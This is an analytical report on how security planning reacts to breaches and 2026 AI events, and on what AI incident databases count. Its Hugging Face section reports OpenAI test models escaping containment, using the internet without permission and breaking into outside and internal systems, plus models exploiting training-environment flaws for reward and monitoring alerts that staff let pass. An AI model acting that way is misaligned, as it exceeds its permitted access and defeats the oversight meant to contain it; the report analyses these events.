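Intruders often get in with stolen credentials, so better logins protect against much more than a repeat of one breach. That made the sprint the best targeted of these measures. CERT also addressed a general problem, because every serious software flaw needs a fix and a way to tell people about it. The software declarations were the clearest example of a response to the last attack alone. The pipeline directives fall in between, because their controls were sensible but at first applied only to the industry that had just been in the news.

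Applying a security control to too few organizations can do as much harm as choosing the wrong control. After the OPM breach, the government improved the logins of its own agencies. Six years later, Colonial Pipeline, which ran critical infrastructure, still had a remote-access profile without two-factor authentication. In effect, officials had treated the OPM breach as evidence only about federal agencies, when it was evidence about any organization that relied on passwords, including Colonial.

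Reacting to the last attack can also weaken defenses elsewhere. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarizes research on the government's failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Birkland and his co-author concluded that the national focus on homeland security after September 11, 2001, which had drawn attention away from natural disasters, did more to erode the government's ability to manage disasters than the division of powers between federal and state governments. In its audit of Executive Order 14028, GAO did not look for similar losses, such as security work that agencies postponed to meet the order's deadlines.

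The focusing-event account fits the content of the new rules better than the cascade account does. Most of the order dealt with weaknesses that auditors had already reported, as did the sprint's login target. The evidence on timing is less clear. The software declarations and the review board both ended, as one would expect if support had depended on publicity. But they ended under a new president with different views on regulation, so their ending does not show that officials had simply forgotten SolarWinds.

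### Breaches that changed little

All four breaches became well-known policy cases because the government acted on them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a landmark breach leads to new rules. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose breaches by their size or harm, without knowing what followed, and then count how many led to nothing. Researchers rarely study such breaches, so the published cases probably make governments look more responsive than they are.

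Salt Typhoon is a good candidate for the missing group. The hackers reached the communications of prominent Americans and data on a vast number of others, and they went undetected for months or years. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) recall that when the breach became public in October 2024, many people expected it to be a wake-up call. The review board opened an investigation, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed security requirements for telephone companies. But the investigation ended when the board was dismissed, and the commission, under new leadership, withdrew its proposal in November 2025.

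Political timing may explain why the government responded more strongly to SolarWinds than to Salt Typhoon better than the visibility of the damage does. Colonial's shutdown affected fuel supplies, but SolarWinds was quiet espionage, like Salt Typhoon, and it still led to an executive order with 115 provisions. SolarWinds became public a month before an administration that wanted more security regulation took office, and Salt Typhoon three months before one that wanted less. If timing is the reason, the difference in response is a poor guide to which breach was stronger evidence of danger.

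## How security planning responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Salt Typhoon was a long and damaging intrusion that changed few rules. In April 2026, by contrast, American and British officials acted within days of an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic about the abilities of its newest model, although no attack had taken place. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

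Anthropic's announcement gave security chiefs no victims to count, so they could not use it to update a base rate in the usual way. Like the break-in, which was possibly the first of its kind, it mattered mainly because it showed what had become possible.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to partners such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organizations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

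The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large Wall Street banks to make sure they knew of the risk and were preparing for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, so attending took little extra effort. The following Monday, Goldman Sachs' chief executive told analysts that the bank was "accelerating our investment in" cyber defenses, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*.

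On April 15, two British ministers published an open letter about what ordinary companies should do. The official text, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), is addressed to British business leaders. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) mistakenly describes it as a letter to Anthropic's leaders, which would have made it about controlling the developer.

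The ministers cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute, which had found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that the abilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. Yet Kendall and Jarvis recommended the same basic measures against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a government-backed certificate for basic security, and sign up for a free warning service.

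The letter was therefore meant to raise the priority of security as a whole, without steering money toward AI products. A company that followed it would have fixed outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups, all of which base rates already justified fixing. Black, of the British communications regulator Ofcom, also wrote to operators of essential services, told them to follow official advice and promised to check on their progress.

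Some observers doubted that the alarm was justified. American Banker quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, who called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam, who thought the new model was fairly normal. The security firm Aisle gave small, cheap models the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and reported that the models recovered much of the same analysis.

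Aisle's test weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, but it gives little reason for calm. If cheap models that anyone can download do much of what Mythos does, attackers may already have that ability, and restricting access to Mythos protects less than it seems to. The test also started from known flaws, and recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one in a large body of code.

By mid-May the response was creating more work for bank staff. Mythos was finding hundreds or even thousands of weaknesses in banks' systems, most of them rated low to moderate risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Banks were fixing some of these weaknesses in days, when they might once have taken weeks, and two people told Reuters that the work could force banks to take systems offline more often. Mythos cost $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text)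 read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model, although Anthropic offered partners $100 million in credits.

Sources at the banks said Mythos was very good at combining several minor weaknesses into a serious one. If so, the old ratings were too low, which would justify the rush to fix thousands of minor flaws. By this point the banks were also acting on direct evidence from their own systems, so the original announcement mattered less. Smaller banks had to rely on what larger ones told them, because they lacked access to the model and, in some cases, the money and computing power to run it.

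European bank supervisors were calmer at first. In April, three supervisory sources told Reuters that they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos through their existing processes. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said Mythos was not causing panic there. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks, took a harder line on May 13, when one of its senior supervisors told banks that lacking access to Mythos was no excuse for inaction, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

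On July 7 the ECB asked the banks to submit action plans by October 31 (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026). It told them to start with systems exposed to the internet, then replace outdated technology and improve their ability to recover from an attack (ECB, 2026). The ECB made these demands even though nobody had publicly shown Mythos attacking a European institution, as The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security as AI shifts the threat* had already noted.

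The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone than the ECB that week, according to the reporter Canepa, even though the Fed had helped summon bankers on the first day and the ECB's supervisors had started out calm. Part of the reason may be that large American banks could test their own systems with Mythos while euro area banks still could not, so European supervisors had less evidence that their banks were safe.

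### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them.

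The facts came out in stages. Willison (2026) gives the dates of the first two disclosures, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarizes the technical report OpenAI published later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but staff on call let the test continue |
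| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by AI agents running on an unknown model |
| July 19 | Agents find a flaw that leads them into OpenAI's own internal systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report describes the missed warnings |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

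A security chief who changed plans on July 16 knew only that an unidentified AI system had attacked a company over a weekend, and might reasonably have suspected criminals. Five days later, the chief would have known that the attack came from an AI developer's badly contained test. The first account was a reason to spend on defenses against attackers who use AI, while the second was also a reason to ask which AI developers can reach the company's systems and how they test their models. Waiting five days would have improved the decision considerably, with little risk for a company that the agents had not affected.

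OpenAI's own response slowed its work but was well targeted. It tightened controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and locked away the research model that the technical report later identified as the main driver of the break-in. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. In late August it was still pausing some work and delaying the release of a model called Astra.

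Better containment would address only part of the cause. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. It also said in July that the incident showed a need for stronger alignment, meaning training that makes models behave as their developers intend.

In Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. This timing fits the focusing-event account of new rules.

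The bill also might not have required OpenAI to report the incident that the sponsors cited. Its reporting duty covers a short list of severe events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. State officials used powers they already had. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents.

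In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Those disclosures made the Hugging Face case look less like a rare accident at one careless company. People outside the labs still cannot calculate how often such break-ins happen, because they don't know how many of these tests the labs run.

### How far budgets moved

Security chiefs were hearing about Mythos, Hugging Face and new AI products at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of either event on their budgets. The 2026 surveys can still show whether spending jumped and whether AI became the top security priority only after April.

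The IANS survey of 500 American security executives, published in September, found little sign of a jump in budgets in the year of Mythos. The 5% average growth was barely above the previous year's, and Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that the median company's budget did not grow. Budgets were flat for 45% of respondents and cut for 10%. The remaining 45% had increases, slightly below the 47% reported a year earlier in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025).

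AI was the most common priority for new money, chosen by 69% of respondents, but they could choose several priorities and did not necessarily rank it first. According to Muncaster, 51% chose automation of security operations and 39% chose better control over logins and access.

Company finances seem to have affected security budgets more than news did. Budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies with venture capital backing but only 1% at government and nonprofit organizations. Of the security chiefs whose budgets had shrunk, 78% blamed companywide cost-cutting. Among those with growing budgets, 48% cited increased business or operational risk as a reason, and only 3% cited a major breach in their industry.

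That 3% is weaker evidence of indifference to incidents than it looks. Mythos was not a breach, and Hugging Face was outside most respondents' industries, so a security chief worried about either would probably have chosen the broader answer about risk. Many companies had also set their 2026 budgets before April. Expectations for 2027 are a better measure of the reaction, and 64% of respondents expected their budgets to increase, though they may be too optimistic.

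Surveys by firms with a commercial interest in the subject report faster growth. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders worldwide and found that more than 80% were still increasing budgets into 2027. In October, Zhang and Colby surveyed 100 security chiefs for the venture capital firm a16z, and 87% expected spending to rise. All of them worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Both surveys also report plans, which may not be funded.

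Journalists got similarly mixed answers. In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* described security leaders who had new budgets and their boards' support but could not decide among attack simulations, tools that look for flaws, hired testers, and rewards for outsiders who report bugs. A month later, Alspach (2026) reported in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* that many organizations were asking their security teams to protect AI systems without extra funding. Most of the people quoted in the two articles work for companies that sell security products or services, and their accounts may differ because they have different customers.

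AI was also a leading priority before Mythos. On March 19, the research firm ETR (2026) reported that protecting generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority in a survey of 517 security leaders. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that nearly 90% of security chiefs in retail and hospitality expected to spend more on AI-related security. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) shows that the retail and hospitality survey was public by April 6. The shift toward AI therefore began before the two events of 2026, though they may have strengthened it.

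### What lost money or attention

According to Hinton, software, including AI, rose from 29% to 35% of the average security budget in a year, while staff fell from 39% to 37%. Everything else must therefore have fallen from 32% to 28%. The table applies those shares to a company that spent $1 million on security in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026, with 5% growth | 2026, with a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|
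| Software, including AI | $290,000 | $367,500 | $350,000 |
| Staff | $390,000 | $388,500 | $370,000 |
| Everything else | $320,000 | $294,000 | $280,000 |

With average budget growth, this company spends $77,500 more on software, more than its $50,000 budget increase. Staff spending barely changes in dollars, though it buys less work if wages have risen. With a flat budget, the company cuts staff spending by $20,000 and everything else by $40,000.

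The figures are only a rough guide, because they combine averages from two surveys. IANS also added a separate category for AI in 2026, which accounts for 3% of the average budget, or about $30,000 at this company. At least half of software's gain therefore came from other kinds of software or from price increases. Some AI security spending does not appear in security budgets, because 38% of organizations pay for it through their IT, data or innovation budgets.

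Few companies seem to be dismissing security staff to pay for AI. Only 4% of the chiefs in the a16z survey expected to cut headcount in 2027. But 53% of those in the IANS survey expected AI to reduce their need for additional staff, so AI will probably limit new hiring more than it causes layoffs.

The a16z survey also asked security chiefs which projects had dropped in priority. They recalled that managing known weaknesses and collecting security logs had topped their lists for 2026, whereas all seven leading projects for 2027 involved AI. This comparison may overstate the change, because the 2027 list includes using AI to automate security operations and repair flaws, which can be the same work done with a different tool.

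Hospitality Net reports that security chiefs in retail and hospitality often expected to pay for AI projects with money from their existing budgets. None of these figures show which controls companies gave up, or whether those controls were preventing more harm than the AI products will.

### What companies told investors

Budget surveys have only recently included questions about AI, but company filings are a longer record of whether AI incidents change what companies treat as important. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead investors.

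*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. An AI model sorted the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into the same 24 types, such as security vulnerabilities or discrimination. A human coder checked samples of both and agreed closely with the model.

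For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had published filings both before and after the incident. For these, the researchers could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| | Disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed after | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
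| Not disclosed after | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not already disclosed, only 9% were followed by disclosure at the next opportunity. Even that figure may overstate the effect of incidents, because nearly two-thirds of those cases began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were expanding their AI warnings generally.

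In 845 cases, companies had warned of a risk before it materialized. In 88% of these cases, they then left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding information about the risk. They reported the incident itself in ten cases.

The headline figure, that companies failed to disclose the risk type in 50% of incidents, is too pessimistic for a security chief. The rate was 98% for incidents involving broad social harms, such as disinformation, but 33% for system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, and 19% for system failures between 2024 and 2026. Across all types, it fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

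This improvement came mostly from a general change in what companies disclosed. Warnings about different kinds of AI risk increased together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which Allmendinger and colleagues interpret as a shared shock. Like the budget surveys from before Mythos, the filings suggest that companies respond more to a broad sense that AI matters than to particular incidents, including their own. Some companies may have added warnings mainly because others did. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings predicted later breaches less well after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include them regardless of their exposure.

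The study's limits bias its results in different directions. Matching by type can overstate disclosure, because a vague warning can count as disclosure of a specific danger. Coarser matching would leave fewer gaps, but even with seven broad categories, 42% of incidents remained undisclosed throughout. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

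Filings are also a poor guide to security planning. One misleading AI-generated image may be too minor to interest Alphabet's investors, and a company can fix a system without telling them. Snap, for example, added safeguards to its chatbot after an incident. The study is good evidence that incidents rarely change what companies tell investors, but much weaker evidence about what companies fix.

### Overreaction or early warning

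Some of the response to Mythos looks like overreaction. The warning described no attack, and it came from a company that stood to gain from the attention. Banks still competed for access to an expensive product, and supervisors demanded plans. Jones reports that, according to IANS researchers, sellers were racing to profit from the excitement by adding AI features to their security tools.

Officials can make a good case for their response. The British government had run its own tests of Mythos rather than relying only on Anthropic's word, and most of what the ministers and the ECB asked for would also help against ordinary attackers. A bank that replaces outdated software has not wasted its money even if the fears about Mythos prove exaggerated. AI-assisted attacks also became more common that autumn. The case is weaker for companies that bought specialized AI products because those products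 were widely discussed.

Acting before the first attack can be right even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose a bank can repair a group of flaws six months early for an extra $200,000. If attackers used a tool like Mythos against the bank during those months, the early repair would prevent a $4 million loss. The repair is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 5%. In April 2026 nobody could know that chance precisely, but a bank did not need a precise figure to judge whether it was above 5%.

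How useful Mythos was as an early warning depends on what defenders did with the time it gave them. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI told American Banker that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and that its partners could fix them before the details became public. The large American banks seem to have used that head start. Four months later, though, Axios found that many companies were still debating which controls to buy. BCG found that only 23% of its respondents had set up monitoring or logging for their AI agents.

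Some of this delay may have been sensible, because new products were appearing so quickly that a company that bought one in May might have regretted it by August. But uncertainty about products was no reason to postpone the basics, which companies could do without first deciding which AI tool was best. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, advised companies to begin with detecting attacks, responding to them and repairing known weaknesses.

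OpenAI's handling of its test is a clearer case of underreaction. In May its staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and in June they traced an alert to agents moving through its network. This was direct evidence that its own containment was failing, and it was far more relevant to OpenAI than any story about another company. Pausing the test then would probably have been much less disruptive than the investigation and delays that followed.

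The staff on call did not know how the test would end, and a company that stops work at every alert would finish little. OpenAI says that some of the early signs could have triggered a faster response only "with the benefit of hindsight". That excuse is more convincing for the June alert alone than for the two warnings together, because the May observations had already shown that the agents could get out.

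## What AI incident databases count and what they miss

A security chief who suspects that headlines exaggerate a danger may want to check them against a count of past cases. Two public databases count AI incidents, but their totals differ widely. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed 9,218. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

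Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the total in any AI incident database mixes how often AI causes harm per use (the base rate), how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

### Editors and automated sorting

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. The system need not be the main cause, but editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They do not investigate whether each allegation is true.

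The databases' rules generally exclude hypothetical dangers, routine outages, and errors that occur only in testing. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors may record an incident when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not when the robot shuts itself down.

The break-in at Hugging Face should qualify as an incident under these rules because OpenAI's models harmed another company. The unauthorized internet use that OpenAI's staff saw in May probably would not have qualified by itself. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos described a danger that had not harmed anyone, which the editors would class as an "issue" instead of an incident.

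Editors normally put all articles about an event, including coverage of later lawsuits and official findings, in a single record. They may create one record for a coordinated campaign and separate records for notable events within it. A record can therefore represent one victim or thousands, and the same victim can appear in two records.

The OECD relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the monitor lists the event under the most common label. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and then began reclassifying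 older entries, so its totals can change without any new incidents or hazards.

### Why the totals differ

Hazards explain only part of the gap, since the monitor also has more than six times as many incidents. It covers more languages and does not depend on people submitting articles. But duplicates inflate its total. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a family sues a company a year after a death, the lawsuit may become a second incident in the monitor, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the existing record.

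Composite stories, which describe a pattern or several cases at once, distort both databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries in the OECD's monitor, but only four separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. The AI Incident Database had 14 matching records, eight of which described individual cases. The smaller database seems to have been more complete here, although the researchers could download the monitor's entries only in batches of 100 and may have missed some.

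A language model that estimated the number of harms, instead of records, found two in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite records accounted for nearly all of the increase. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

### The rise in 2025

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If incidents were independent, chance alone would very rarely produce a 55% rise, but wider use of AI or more thorough reporting could, even if AI became no more dangerous. Atherton, who edits the database, attributes the growth partly to increased media scrutiny (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). The OECD's monitor also shows a sharp rise, peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026, but this is weak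 confirmation because the two databases probably draw on much of the same news.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, excluding China, whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey is more relevant to a security chief than the database count because it has a denominator, the number of organizations asked. But it misses most harm to the public, such as scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

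The total also hides large differences between types of incident. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. These figures come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by risk type and severity.

The tracker's severity ratings are not yet reliable enough to show a trend. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents from the same reports. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but a model could meet that standard and still often be wrong.

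### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to an invented case in which a company's AI agent copies confidential files.

| Filter | What must happen | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Nobody sees that the agent copied the files |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes an AI failure | Staff blame a stolen password |
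| Recording | A record exists and survives | The company deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company's lawyers keep it private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor considers the AI's role too uncertain |

Small differences at each filter become large ones because the probabilities multiply. An event with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of passing all six, while an event with a 50% chance at each has less than a 2% chance. If both kinds of event were equally common, the first would appear in the database about 34 times as often.

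Incident databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related events, especially if the victims speak English and complain publicly. Examples include a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that go through the courts have a moderate chance of being included. Slow and scattered harms are the least likely to be included, as when a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people from certain postcodes and no reporter notices.

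The habits of a few people also affect which incidents get into a database. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. The most common sources were American and British outlets, led by The Guardian. By spring 2026 the database had received submissions from 123 named contributors, as well as anonymous ones.

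Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that seven of the incidents they studied involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. They suspect that the number may reflect the interests of a small team of editors who submitted many of the articles.

The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of media attention, let alone harm, so it could mislead a security chief who takes it as a sign of importance. The number ranged from 1 to 58, and the database's designers had expected it to indicate public interest. But Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles about an incident. One submitter told them about stopping a search when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out, so the number depends partly on how much free time one person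 has.

### Inherited salience

A database built from news has the same bias toward striking incidents that a security chief might hope to correct by using it. In the Cyentia Institute's data, incidents in the news tended to cost much more than typical ones. Atherton and McGregor list availability bias among the common errors of their own editors, who can favor publicized, English-language incidents because they are easy to find. They recommend checking local newspapers and regulators' notices and searching in other languages, but editors can do this only when they have time.

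One famous incident can create an apparent trend. Suppose AI agents damage company systems 1,000 times a year, and 2% of these cases reach a database. If a famous case then makes reporters more interested and the share rises to 3%, the database's count rises from 20 to 30. A security chief checking whether the famous case was part of a trend would see a 50% increase, although the agents were causing no more damage than before.

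Treating the data as a record of media attention is one way to avoid this mistake. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper, sorts the OECD monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. But shares can also mislead, because a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises. If reports about privacy rose from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 200, their share would fall from 20% to 15%.

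### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a precise question: among a defined group with a defined opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using official records if they exist and partial sources or expert opinion if they don't. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no answer.

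Their main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure is the number of such conversations, and harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The researchers used ChatGPT's user numbers and market share to estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

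OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every chatbot and every month. They then multiplied the result by the share of replies in such conversations that OpenAI had rated undesirable. They put that second share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

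| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with undesirable replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, but the rate of harm fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division as 3/1.7 but gives nearly the right result, 0.55.) Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

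The researchers calculated harm from rough inputs, multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesirable replies, so the fall in the rate is just the fall in that share, averaged over each year. It therefore depends on OpenAI's ratings of its own product and on the assumption that its competitors improved equally. The ratings also measure what chatbots wrote, not how many people were harmed. An error in the number of users would affect the rate less, because it would change both totals.

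Yearly totals also hide changes within a year. Under the same assumptions, chatbots gave undesirable replies in about 31,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, despite having seven times as many users by then. The yearly total rose over the same period.

The researchers simulated how errors in their estimates might affect the conclusion. In 59% of the simulations, exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. In 10% both rose, and 32% gave no clear classification. These percentages are rough too, because the researchers themselves chose the likely size of the errors.

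### Driverless cars and AI as a whole

Estimates of harm are better for driverless cars, because the American road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. It recorded 537 reports of crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. These 1,558 reports outnumber all the incidents in the AI Incident Database, although some crashes may have more than one report.

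Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars traveled about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the estimate depends on the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. The researchers averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would put the 2025 crash rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

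In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues attempted a similar comparison for the most advanced AI systems in general. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two data sources.

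This is weaker evidence of improving safety than the crash data. The incident index combines the AI Incident Database's records with lawsuits, banned accounts and content that AI companies removed or reported, so it includes harms that companies prevented. The lead author also works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in how risky AI seems.

More basically, the ratio could fall because reporting fails to keep up with usage. Recorded incidents roughly doubled over the period, while companies' spending on access to advanced AI models grew 25-fold. A small group of submitters and editors could hardly process 25 times as many cases, so recorded incidents per dollar spent would probably have fallen even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting strongly affects the data.

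Harm and exposure are even harder to estimate separately for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed ones usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies.

### What reporting laws add

The driverless-car data are useful because many companies must report even fairly ordinary crashes and anyone can examine the data. The new AI reporting laws set higher thresholds for reporting and keep more of the information within government. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' account of the laws as of May 2026.

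| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted June 2024 | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, and developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | No duty to share reports publicly |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |
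| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |

In the EU, incident reports about high-risk AI systems go to national authorities, while those about general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office, and nobody is required to combine them. The legal definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

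These laws may help officials investigate individual cases that would otherwise stay secret. They will do much less for a manufacturer's security chief, who cannot read the reports and whose company's most likely AI failures fall below the reporting thresholds. A regulator could make the reports more useful by publishing anonymous summaries, since a firm can learn from a failure without knowing which company had it.

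A duty to report incidents also provides a count of incidents but not the amount of use needed to calculate a rate. The road safety regulator's rule supplied the number of crashes, but the researchers had to estimate mileage from figures published by an industry association and Waymo. The EU AI Act requires some developers to monitor their systems after release, but it specifies no method for analyzing the data. Unless developers report how much people use their systems, officials will have to estimate usage to calculate rates of AI incidents. They should also expect a jump in reports when a new law takes effect, because companies will begin to report events they previously kept private.

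Trout and colleagues recommend adding a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at NIST, modeled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Such a system could collect near misses and smaller failures that the laws leave out. The number of reports would still depend on who chose to report, so the system would be better for learning how AI systems fail than for estimating how often they do.

### What a count can support

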